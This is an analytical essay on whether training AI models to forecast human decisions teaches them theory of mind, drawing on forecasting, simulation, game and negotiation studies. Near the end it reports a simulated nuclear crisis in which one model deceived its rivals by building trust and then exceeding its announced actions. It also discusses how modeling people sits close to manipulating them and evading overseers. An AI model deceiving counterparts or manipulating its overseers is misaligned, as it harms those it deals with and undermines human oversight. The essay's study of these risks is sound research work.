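The most accurate forecaster focused more on powerful players than the others did, and the least accurate focused on them much less. The same was true of base rates, however, and the most accurate forecaster differed most from the others in how often it considered its own possible mistakes. The researchers had built it with general techniques, including averaging runs, adding forecasts on related questions and correcting biases, none of which specifically targets theory of mind. Its explanations also followed a template that the other models didn't have, which may have affected the rankings.

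### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers use language models to simulate the people whose behavior they want to predict. This is closer to step 3, because the system models each person explicitly and the forecaster counts what the simulated people do.

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real Americans from election surveys and used it to predict how each person had voted. It was usually right about individuals. But the descriptions included party and ideology, so it could do well mostly by matching Republicans to Republican candidates. The 2020 election was a harder test because it came after the model's training data ended. GPT-3 gave Donald Trump about 47% of the respondents' votes, while the real respondents gave him 41%.

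In a larger test before the 2024 European Parliament elections, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) had three language models predict the behavior of about 26,000 eligible voters. They report in *United in Diversity?* that the predictions largely failed, that accuracy differed between countries and languages, and that the models needed detailed information about each voter's attitudes. Those attitudes are measured beliefs. If pollsters have to collect them first, the simulation should be compared with a simple equation that uses the same answers, such as the one PollyVote applies to voters' expectations.

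Simulated people have done better at predicting survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments that showed different messages to representative samples of Americans and compared their answers. They had GPT-4 predict how people with various backgrounds would respond to each message, and averaged the results. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was just as strong for experiments that weren't yet published when the model's training data ended, so the accuracy didn't come simply from memorized results.

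That is impressive, but the predicted effects were generally too large. A politician can choose the best of five slogans from their ranking alone, but forecasting an election requires knowing whether a slogan moves the vote by one point or five. The reversals described in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* are also a reason for caution when an experiment differs from those the model was trained on.

Richer information about a person makes the simulation more accurate. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. The model matched about 69% of the person's answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves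 (0.69 / 0.81). Models given only demographic facts were about 71% as accurate.

The interviews helped predict attitudes and personality, but gave no clear advantage in economic games, where participants decide how much to trust or share with others. Forecasting a political decision may be more like predicting choices in these games than predicting survey answers. Forecasters also can't interview Burnham for two hours about his plans.

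Other researchers train models directly on people's choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialized models in almost every experiment. Be.FM (2025) is a similar open model that can also infer people's characteristics from their behavior.

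Centaur seems to rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, which may be enough to predict choices this well in familiar tasks without understanding what the participants were trying to do. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this by replacing the instructions for several tasks with an order to always press the same key. Someone who understood the order would have pressed that key every time, but Centaur still predicted the choices of the original participants, who had never received the order. In some tasks it did so better than the specialized models.

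### Language models as governments

Language models can also play the parties in a dispute, as Green's students did when they acted out conflicts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses four classroom simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Students had played each side over two rounds, choosing one economic, one security and one political action from a list, and language models then played the same roles. The study compares the models' choices with the students', so a model that matched the students exactly would still forecast poorly if the real governments acted differently.

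*ThinkTank-ME* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting system and tests it on real events in the Middle East. The system receives a partial record of an event, such as that Israel will threaten someone on a certain day, and has to predict the target. It combines several models, which the researchers call experts, trained on events in different countries. None of these models role-plays a government or simulates its reasoning.

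The combined system was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 22.7% for a single model trained on all the data and 23.5% for GPT-4o with no special training. A majority vote among the experts was right 23.6% of the time, so voting alone gave about half of the improvement over the single model. Averaging several forecasts usually helps even when they come from identical models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts' knowledge of particular countries contributed. Li and colleagues could have checked this by holding the same vote among several copies of the single model.

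Many simulations have never been compared with real events. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, 15 of which judged the results only by whether they seemed plausible. That is a weak test, because language models are very good at writing plausible stories. The benchmark instead reconstructs political actors from public records, scores the simulated actors against what the real ones are known to have done, and compares every score with a trivial baseline.

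The baseline matters a great deal when predicting how politicians will vote. If legislators vote with their party 95% of the time, a simulated legislator that is right 94% of the time may seem realistic, but it is less accurate than always predicting a party-line vote. The simulation is useful only if it does better on the other 5% of votes, when legislators break with their party. A second comparison would give the same model the same facts and ask it for a forecast directly, instead of having it role-play a legislator. If role-play did better, the improvement would come from simulating the legislators, since the model and facts would be the same.

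## What training on forecasting questions teaches a model

If step 4 is right, training a model on thousands of forecasting questions and rewarding it for accuracy will teach it to represent what people believe, whether or not the developer wanted that.

### How OpenForecaster learned

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, starting from the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B. OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

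Its questions came from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions on each article. A second model discarded unclear questions and removed hints, which left 52,183 out of roughly 745,000. A typical question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The articles already contain the answers, so nobody has to wait for the events.

OpenForecaster learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It reads a question along with up to five excerpts from older news and writes eight responses, each with an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is one point for a right answer plus a score adapted from the Brier score:

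Right answer: reward = 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
Wrong answer: reward = −q²

An algorithm then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In one example, the question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitors. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, with 95% confidence. That was wrong and scores −0.90 by this formula. After 400 training steps, it gave the same answer with 70% confidence, which scores −0.49. After 800, it answered Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, with 70% confidence, which was right and scores 1.91. According to the question's background, the secretary of state issues such directives, and the model relied on this in its last explanation. It did not have to work out what either official wanted.

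The formula rewards honest probabilities. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a probability q, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. The extra point for a right answer matters when the model is unsure. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.11 on average with the extra point and only 0.01 without it. When Chandak and colleagues left the point out, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

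The reward depends only on the answer and its probability. A response that reasons about Rubio's aims gets the same reward as one that relies on his job title, if both give the same answer and probability. Training therefore favors theory of mind only where it leads to better answers than the model's other methods.

### What improved

On 302 new questions, OpenForecaster got a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model with 15 times as many parameters. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test academic knowledge and reasoning. So the training taught the model a general ability to judge how likely its own answers are to be right, which is different from judging what other people believe.

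In a small sample of news questions, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% on world news and did not change on sport. This slightly favors step 4, because world news depends more on leaders' decisions than sport does. But there were only 20 world news questions, and the articles about them may have been more informative than those about sport.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where such gains come from. They trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each set. The table gives Brier scores summed over all possible answers. Lower is better, and giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.

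| | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Model after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Training improved the score from 0.702 to 0.628 (lower is better), and about four-fifths of that 0.074 gain came from making better use of the same articles. Without articles, the untrained model did worse than giving every answer the same probability, while the trained model did about as well as that. The model probably learned, in part, to be less confident when it knew little. It could also have learned to better understand what leaders want, or just to judge better which articles to trust.

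Neither study tested theory of mind before and after training, and no later study seems to have done so. Theory of mind may not have improved along with forecasting, because even closely related skills don't always improve together. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on yes-or-no questions, its score on open-ended ones barely changed, from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. In *FutureWorld* (2026), however, models trained on yes-or-no questions also improved on a benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical ones. The effect of training can also depend on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), identical training in mathematics changed two models' performance in opposite directions on many other tasks.

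### Learning from the crowd's price

Outcomes are a noisy training signal. If an event has a 10% chance, the right forecast is 10%, but one time in ten the event happens and training rewards the response that most overestimated its chance. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis posted online in June 2026, Levy (2025) therefore rewarded models for matching current Polymarket prices.

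Levy first measured the effect of the noise using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model learned from the correct answers. For a second, Levy treated each answer as a probability, so an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of being replaced with 100 and was otherwise replaced with 0. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for using the right format, was right about 67.5% of the time, so the second model had learned nothing useful from the noisy answers.

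Levy then trained small models on 512 Polymarket questions, with a summary of the news for each. The error for each question was

error = −[m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p)]

where m is the market price and p the model's forecast. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.69. A model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 1.66, far worse than that, to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, had an error of 0.62. These figures measure agreement with the market, so they don't show which model would have predicted the events better.

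When Levy trained models on outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that a flaw in how the training compared rewards had weakened those results. OpenForecaster and AlphaBet avoided the flaw, used more questions, and learned from outcomes successfully.

A model that copies market prices learns to predict beliefs, but they are the traders' beliefs about the event. Suppose traders put early elections at 11% and only 6% of them happen. A model trained on prices would learn to repeat the traders' mistake and answer 11%, instead of the 6% it would learn from outcomes. It might learn that a denial from Burnham lowers the price by two points without learning why he issued it. Copying prices can also leave a model far too ready to accept false information in its input. One summary in Levy's data wrongly implied that a ceasefire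 between Israel and Iran had already failed by the terms of the question. A trained model answered 100%, although the market price was 0.6%.

### Systems that learned about beliefs by predicting

ToMnet, a 2018 neural network cited in *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), is a good precedent for step 4. It learned to predict simple simulated agents by observing what they did. Although nobody had built a theory of beliefs into it, it also passed a version of the false-belief test that psychologists give to children, by predicting that agents would act on what they had last seen even after the situation had changed.

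Language models may have learned something similar from text. In 2024, Zhu, Zhang and Wang found that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could identify what characters in a story believed. Changing that activity also changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs, so the model seems to use this information.

Both results show that a system can learn to represent beliefs because doing so helps it predict. Step 4 makes the stronger claim that learning this is unavoidable. The conditions were also more favorable than in forecasting. ToMnet was given many moves by each agent, while OpenForecaster is given one outcome per question, usually with a different decision-maker each time. The language models that Zhu and colleagues probed had learned from ordinary text, without special training in forecasting.

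### A game in which researchers can see the beliefs

Nobody can check a forecaster's guess about what Burnham believes. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by having language models play hide-and-seek against computer programs whose beliefs are numbers the researchers can read.

In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider scores the reverse. The simplest belief-based opponent learns how often the player picks each action. More advanced ones assume that the player is also learning about them. For every round, the simulator records what the opponent believes the player will do and how likely the opponent is to choose each action.

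Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on examples of the best action in past games. Before training, it won about 37% of rounds as seeker and 36% as hider against the most advanced opponent used in its training, and afterward it won 52% and 49%. Choosing at random wins half the rounds against any opponent, so the model may mostly have become harder to predict. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model won 52% of rounds as seeker but only 35% as hider.

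A second version of the training also taught the model to name the opponent's strategy and next action. This improved its play too, but did not give it accurate beliefs about the opponent. The table gives the average squared difference between the models' reported probabilities and the true probabilities in the simulator.

| What the model estimated | Error (lower is better) | Error from always answering 50% |
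|---|---|---|
| Opponent's belief, after Qwen's training to play | 0.0161 | 0.0105 |
| Opponent's belief, after further training that included beliefs (two runs) | 0.0153 and 0.0154 | 0.0105 |
| Opponent's next action, before training on action probabilities | 0.0812 | 0.0587 |
| Opponent's next action, after training on action probabilities | 0.0099 | 0.0587 |
| Opponent's belief, GPT-5.4 using only past rounds | 0.0272 | 0.0126 |

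The belief reports were all worse than always answering 50%. The tests of Qwen's reports used only six matches, but their results fit how the game works. A seeker who thinks there is a 51% chance that the opponent will choose the first action makes the same move as one who thinks the chance is 99%, so a model can play well with very inaccurate probabilities.

Training on the opponent's action probabilities is closer to training a forecaster, and it worked much better. But the figures in the third and fourth rows come from tests in which Xie and colleagues told the model its opponent's type and settings. On a new set of matches, the trained model's error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 without it. Extra training that left the information out of half the examples reduced the error without it to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of extra training that always included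 it. Forecasts of the two more advanced opponents improved, but forecasts of the simplest one got worse. For the most advanced opponent, the forecasts were still not clearly better than always answering 50%.

A political forecaster has the harder task of inferring what type of leader Burnham is from his past behavior, because nobody tells it. The model in the game did much worse when it had to make this kind of inference.

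Another version of the model learned to write out the opponent's full mental state before each forecast. If step 3 held here, this should have improved its forecasts. But its error was 0.098, or 0.070 excluding predictions that had no valid answer, and both are worse than always answering 50%. The model that learned only to forecast did far better without reporting any beliefs, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model that reported beliefs had to write much longer answers and carried its own mistakes from one round to the next.

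Xie and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward accurate action probabilities, much as OpenForecaster's training does. In a long run of 120 updates, the model's stated forecasts, best actions and final choices agreed with each other more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts had an error of 0.117, worse than the 0.078 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. The run reused a single batch of games, which may explain the high error. The result shows that each step in an AI forecaster's explanation can follow from the one before even when the first step is wrong.

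GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that newer ones have since surpassed, had a similar weakness. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the action probability almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points. It was much worse at inferring beliefs from past rounds alone, as the last row of the table shows. The past rounds did contain useful evidence, since a program trained on other matches forecast the next action with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, although the program had the advantage of practice against these opponents.

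GPT-5.4 was much better at using the opponent's beliefs than at inferring them. When the researchers then replaced its estimates of those beliefs with the true ones, its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action in 52 of 54 cases instead of 36.

These results count against the word "unavoidably" in step 4, since training improved play and forecasts without producing accurate belief reports. But a model may represent beliefs internally without being able to report them, and Xie and colleagues did not probe its internal activity. The study also covered only one game, with two actions and artificial opponents. In politics, where a leader chooses among many actions and seldom repeats a situation, simple patterns might be less useful for prediction and modeling beliefs might matter more.

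### What the model already knew

Language models already do well on many tests of theory of mind without any training in forecasting. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 a set of psychological tests. All three got perfect scores on stories about false beliefs, including stories about what one character thinks another believes. Forecasting training could not raise those scores, so researchers would need harder tests to detect any improvement.

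They would also have to rule out a general improvement in reasoning. On one set of stories, Claude answered every question correctly when it reasoned first and about 92% correctly when it didn't. De Haan and colleagues attribute such gains to models finding the right solution more reliably, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. A forecaster that learns to check its work might improve on the same tests for the same reason.

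De Haan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at problems they could already sometimes solve. This fits how OpenForecaster learns. If one of its eight responses considers what a minister wants and does better than the rest, training makes such responses more common, but it can't reinforce that kind of reasoning if none of the responses uses it. On this view, forecasting practice would draw out theory of mind that the model had already learned from text. That might still matter to a developer worried about what the system can do, since an ability is more dangerous when a model uses it reliably.

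Training a model directly on theory of mind can make it a better negotiator. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model improved after learning from examples of inferring what the other side wanted, choosing an action and anticipating the response. Telling the untrained model to follow the same steps made it negotiate worse. Before training, it was fairly good at inferring preferences and weakest at predicting what the other side would do next.

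Researchers could test what forecasting training adds by training three copies of one model for the same length of time: one on questions about leaders' decisions, one on questions about storms and river levels, and one on mathematics. If all three improved equally on new tests of theory of mind, the gain would come from practice at reasoning. If only the first improved, that would be good evidence for a weaker version of step 4. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several starting models before calling the effect unavoidable.

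### Shortcuts and the choice of questions

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's reward, and the easiest method is often a shortcut. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer in their text. A model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

Relying on base rates is a more legitimate shortcut. Suppose a training set asks whether leaders will take some dramatic step, and one leader in five wants to take it. Leaders who want to take the step do so 40% of the time, and the others do so 2.5% of the time, so 10% of all the questions end in "yes". The first column of results below shows the Brier scores a model could get on this set. Suppose the developer then drops most of the "no" questions, so that half of the remaining questions end in "yes".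 The last column shows the scores on this balanced set if each forecaster uses the right probabilities for it.

| What the forecaster knows | All questions | Balanced questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it answers 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| How often the answer is "yes" | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Also which leaders want to act | 0.068 | 0.138 |

When a model trains on all the questions, learning to forecast 10% improves its score by 0.16, and learning which leaders want to act adds only about 0.02. The training therefore rewards predicting the status quo much more than understanding leaders. In the balanced set, learning the base rate doesn't improve the score, and learning what leaders want improves it five times as much as before. But the model would also learn to give leaders who want to act an 86% chance of acting, when the true figure is 40%, so somebody would have to correct its forecasts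 before using them.

A model can't answer "no" by default to OpenForecaster's open-ended questions, but it can use other shortcuts. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places, and knowing who holds which office helps a lot. After training, the model correctly named Mike Johnson as the person who would keep a resolution off the floor of the House of Representatives. Johnson is the Speaker, who controls what the House votes on, so the model could get this right without knowing why he would block the resolution.

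Even training on questions about beliefs can fail to teach a model theory of mind. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about what characters in stories believe. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% to over 93% on that kind of story, but fell from 38.5% to under 33% on a different set. In one popular set, a simple rule based on where an object was when a certain character left gave the right answer 95% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues used stories without such shortcuts and had models reason before answering, the improvement carried over much better to new kinds of stories.

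A forecaster's explanations may not reveal which method it uses. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that merely justifies that outcome. A trained model might mention Burnham's ambitions in every forecast about him and still base its probability on how long the parliament has sat.

To teach a forecasting model theory of mind, a developer could choose cases that look the same from outside but in which the leaders believed different things, so that the model could not use base rates to tell them apart. Some cases could come from declassified records, which sometimes show what a government thought during a crisis, although a language model's training data may already include how the crisis ended. To avoid adding to the model's theory of mind, a developer could train it only on questions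 about nature, such as storms and harvests.

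## Predicting people compared with influencing them

Contrary to Step 5, a system that forecasts people well is not necessarily equipped to play against them. Forecasters mostly learn from records of moves that people chose to make, but a player needs to know what would follow a move it selects itself. Even if a forecaster has learned the records perfectly, what followed a move in the records can differ a lot from what would follow if the system made that move.

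### What a concession is worth

Jiang and Wang imagine an assistant that negotiates on someone's behalf and can either make a concession or repeat its offer with a justification. Suppose that half of the people it faces are ready to agree and half are reluctant. A concession raises anyone's chance of accepting on the next turn by ten points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Accept after a concession | Accept after a repeated offer | How often past negotiators conceded |
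|---|---|---|---|
| People ready to agree | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Reluctant people | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Past negotiators conceded mostly when they already expected a deal. Four-fifths of their concessions therefore went to people who were ready to agree, and four-fifths of their repeated offers went to reluctant people. If the transcripts don't reveal who was ready, they show these acceptance rates:

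After a concession: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
After a repeated offer: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

These are the observed probabilities, P(Y | h, a). An assistant that chose its move without knowing who was ready would face equal numbers of both kinds of people either way. The probabilities it needs, P(Y | h, do(a)), are

After a concession: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%
After a repeated offer: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

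In the records, a concession appears to raise the chance of a deal by 40 percentage points, but it actually raises it by ten. Suppose a deal is worth $1,000, or $700 after a concession. Based on the records, conceding would earn $420 on average and repeating the offer would earn $200. Conceding actually earns $315 on average, and repeating the offer earns $350.

Rewarding a model for accuracy on the records would train it to make this mistake, because the forecasts that fit the records are the wrong ones for choosing a move.

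| Forecasts after a concession and after a repeated offer | Brier score on the records (lower is better) | Brier score when the assistant picks moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| 45% and 35% | 0.223 | 0.238 |

Theory of mind could solve the problem. If the assistant could tell from the conversation who was ready to agree, it would forecast 70%, 60%, 20% or 10%, and those forecasts would be right in both settings. It would also find that it should repeat its offer to people who are ready and concede to people who are reluctant, the opposite of what past negotiators mostly did. This approach would earn $370 on average.

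This is the best case for step 5, because a better understanding of the other person improves both the forecast and the choice of move. But it works only if the records contain enough examples of each move with each kind of person. If past negotiators had always conceded to people who were ready, nobody could learn from the records what those people do when the offer stays the same.

Training for accuracy also does little to teach a model the effects of its own moves. A forecaster who knows who is ready but ignores the assistant's move would predict 65% or 15%. When the assistant picks moves at random, accounting for the move shifts each forecast by five percentage points and improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0025 (0.05²).

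### Few studies test responses to a chosen move

Of the 113 works in Jiang and Wang's full sample, published between 1999 and 2026, only two had main evaluations that scored a forecast of a real person's response to an assigned action. One was the tutoring experiment. In the other, researchers randomly assigned people to watch a robot succeed or fail at certain tasks, then tested predictions of how much those people would trust it with different tasks.

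Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the sample's 25 papers on language models and found none that met their conditions. In most of these papers, models answered questions about stories or talked to other models. In three, people took part in the interaction, but none of the three scored a forecast of how a person would respond to a move the system had chosen.

These counts are weak evidence about what language models can do, and the search was incomplete. Jiang and Wang covered only work in English and found both qualifying studies only when they looked specifically for that kind of study, so there may well be others. They also broadened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample. Hewitt and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments nearly meets the conditions because it compared the model's predictions with real people's responses to assigned messages, but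 the model predicted average effects, not how one person would reply in a conversation.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would test this directly. At a preset turn in a negotiation, three predictors estimate the chance that the person will accept. The first sees only the conversation, the second sees only the assistant's move, and the third sees both. The researchers then choose the move at random and score all three forecasts. If the third predictor beat both of the others, that would show it had learned something about how this person responds to this move.

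In the invented example, a perfect predictor given both the conversation and the chosen move would beat one given only the conversation by 0.0025, and the experiment would need about 2,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the experiment on a model before and after forecasting training would test whether the training improves its predictions of how people respond to a chosen move. Step 5 also requires the model to use those predictions well.

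### Winning at poker without studying the players

A system can also beat people without learning anything about them individually. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's (2019) six-player poker program, did not adapt its strategy to its opponents' habits.

Earlier two-player poker programs approximated a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. That guarantee doesn't hold with six players, and Brown and Sandholm aimed only for a program that beat strong humans in practice.

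Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and using no records of human games. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, and made the better actions more likely. During real games, it also searched ahead, allowing for each player to switch between four general styles of play, such as folding more often.

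Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the poker program Pluribus won money over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 15 who had each won at least $1 million in tournaments. Facebook AI put its winnings at about $5 a hand, counting each chip as a dollar. The program represented what a player might do next, but it used the same strategy against everyone.

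Opponent modeling can still increase winnings. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the equilibrium strategy breaks even. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) argues that equilibrium-seeking poker programs are slow to exploit opponents' mistakes, and proposes a program that starts from equilibrium play and adjusts to each opponent's tendencies.

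In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them, then wrote messages that advanced its own plans. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

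Cicero shows that one system can combine inferring intentions with influencing people. But its builders had to combine a language model with separate planning algorithms, so predicting people was not enough to produce a good player. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that in versions of Diplomacy where players cannot communicate, earlier programs had achieved superhuman play without modeling conversation. The more a player needs particular people's cooperation, the more it seems to need to understand them. Badenoch's position is more like Diplomacy than poker, because she can't make a pact unless Reform agrees.

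### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

Payne compared forecasting with success more directly by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose an action from a list. Payne had scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The forecast errors in the table cover every game, but the win counts exclude games in which a model played itself.

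| Model | Average forecast error, in points | Open-ended games won | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The better forecasters won more games, as expected from step 5, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 forecast only slightly less accurately than Claude, yet it lost every open-ended game. It underestimated its rivals by 43 points on average, but Payne found that it often recognized that they were exploiting its restraint and stayed restrained anyway. When a deadline meant it would otherwise certainly lose, it chose much more aggressive actions and won most of its games. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had made it reluctant to escalate. If so, it lost the open-ended games partly because of that reluctance, and better forecasts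 might not have prevented those losses.

Claude lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would demonstrate a nuclear weapon, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full nuclear strike and won. As in Lucas's examples, a pattern stopped holding when the rival's incentives changed.

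In Payne's games, both sides moved at the same time, so the AI models forecast what a rival was about to do, not how it would respond to their next move. Forecasting the response would have been useful, since rivals de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, but Payne did not ask the models to do this. Every model had to make a forecast before acting, so the results can't show whether forecasting helped. Payne could test that by running the same games without the forecasting step. The rivals were all AI models, and people might have reacted differently.

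Claude, the most accurate forecaster, also deceived its rivals successfully. Its actions low on the scale matched what it had announced 84% of the time, but its more dangerous actions went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit later, which would require some idea of what the rival believed.

### Is modeling people close to manipulating them?

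Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant wrote in *Thoughts on Human Models* that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space is the range of possible AI systems, with similar designs close together. A bug or a small misunderstanding during development might therefore turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. Such a system could predict its overseers' mistakes and the loopholes they would miss.

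Going from predicting people to influencing them can take little extra work. If a forecaster can estimate the chance that Reform will accept a pact after each of 100 possible messages from Badenoch, a few lines of code can pick the message with the highest estimate.

However, picking the best message takes more accuracy than forecasting does. Suppose Reform has a 35% chance of accepting whichever message Badenoch sends, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of ten points. Those errors add only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, so the forecaster would look excellent. But the highest of the 100 forecasts would be about 60%, and the message with that forecast would be no better than the rest. When the messages differ by less than the forecast errors, choosing the highest forecast mostly means choosing the largest overestimate. Messages often do differ, though, and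 GPT-4's predictions in the survey experiments were accurate enough to help choose between them.

Garrabrant later explained that his main concern was that overseers may be unable to tell whether a system is modeling people or manipulating them. He was less worried about a system suddenly switching from one to the other. Overseers might be able to see whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but if it is supposed to think about people, it is much harder to see whether it is doing so for the right reasons.

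The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that modeling people makes manipulation easier, and would rather see AI applied to physics and engineering than to sales and marketing. But he thinks avoiding human models altogether would sacrifice too much. When people check how a system reasons and correct it, the system learns about them from the corrections, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to give up a form of oversight that might make the system much safer. Shah also doubts that a system that knows little about people could do many of the jobs people want AI to do.

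Shah and Garrabrant's disagreement therefore depends largely on whether overseers can reliably recognize manipulation. If they can, Shah's approach keeps a useful system and a way to correct it, but otherwise Garrabrant's approach at least gives them something easier to look for.

Lukas Finnveden makes a different distinction in Forethought's 2024 essay. Training a model to forecast can give it new abilities, or help people use abilities it already has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model could correctly predict 80% of people's responses using everything it had learned, but its users can only get it to predict 60%. If training raises these figures to 82% and 75%, the model has gained little new ability, but the gap between what it can do and what its users can get from it has shrunk from 20 points to seven. Finnveden expects forecasting work to shrink that gap somewhat, though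 he is not fully confident. A smaller gap matters for safety because a hidden ability could take developers by surprise, but it doesn't stop users from exploiting the ability once they can access it.

### Different forecasters, different risks

Forecasters trained on human events avoid one problem that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. In their example, an AI designs a city's transit system and people judge whether the design looks good. If the AI models those people, it may learn to make bad designs look convincing. Election forecasts don't depend on approval, because they can be checked against the result. The problem returns if developers also reward the model for explanations that people like, or ask it about events too far in the future to check.

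Garrabrant's concern about oversight still applies to these forecasters. A model that reasons about Burnham's ambitions and fears may be doing what its developers intended, so they can't treat such reasoning as a warning sign. Shah would respond by examining the reasoning more closely. He thinks that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and that human feedback on its reasoning adds very little to this modeling when the task is already about people. Giving up that feedback would therefore reduce oversight without making the forecaster much less capable of manipulation. Finnveden would focus on how much the forecaster could already do before training. If it started as a language model that understood people well, the training may mostly have made that understanding easier to use.

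A forecaster limited to storms or river levels should be easier to oversee, since any reasoning about people would be suspicious. But if the forecaster starts as a general-purpose language model, restricting its questions won't remove what it learned about people from text. Finnveden's distinction is a reason to test for that knowledge even if the forecaster never displays it. Developers who wanted to avoid models of people would have to train a new system on physical measurements. Shah thinks this might be safer for moderately capable systems. He is more worried about extremely capable ones, which might learn about people quickly if doing so served their goals.

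His objection about usefulness is weaker for statistical forecasters. Abramowitz's election equation predicts the result of millions of human decisions from three numbers, but nobody could use it to choose a persuasive message because it can't represent messages. A government could forecast a fair amount with such equations without building a system that understands people. It would lose accuracy where language models do better, and the equations would help little with questions that have no useful record, such as how Reform would react to a particular offer.

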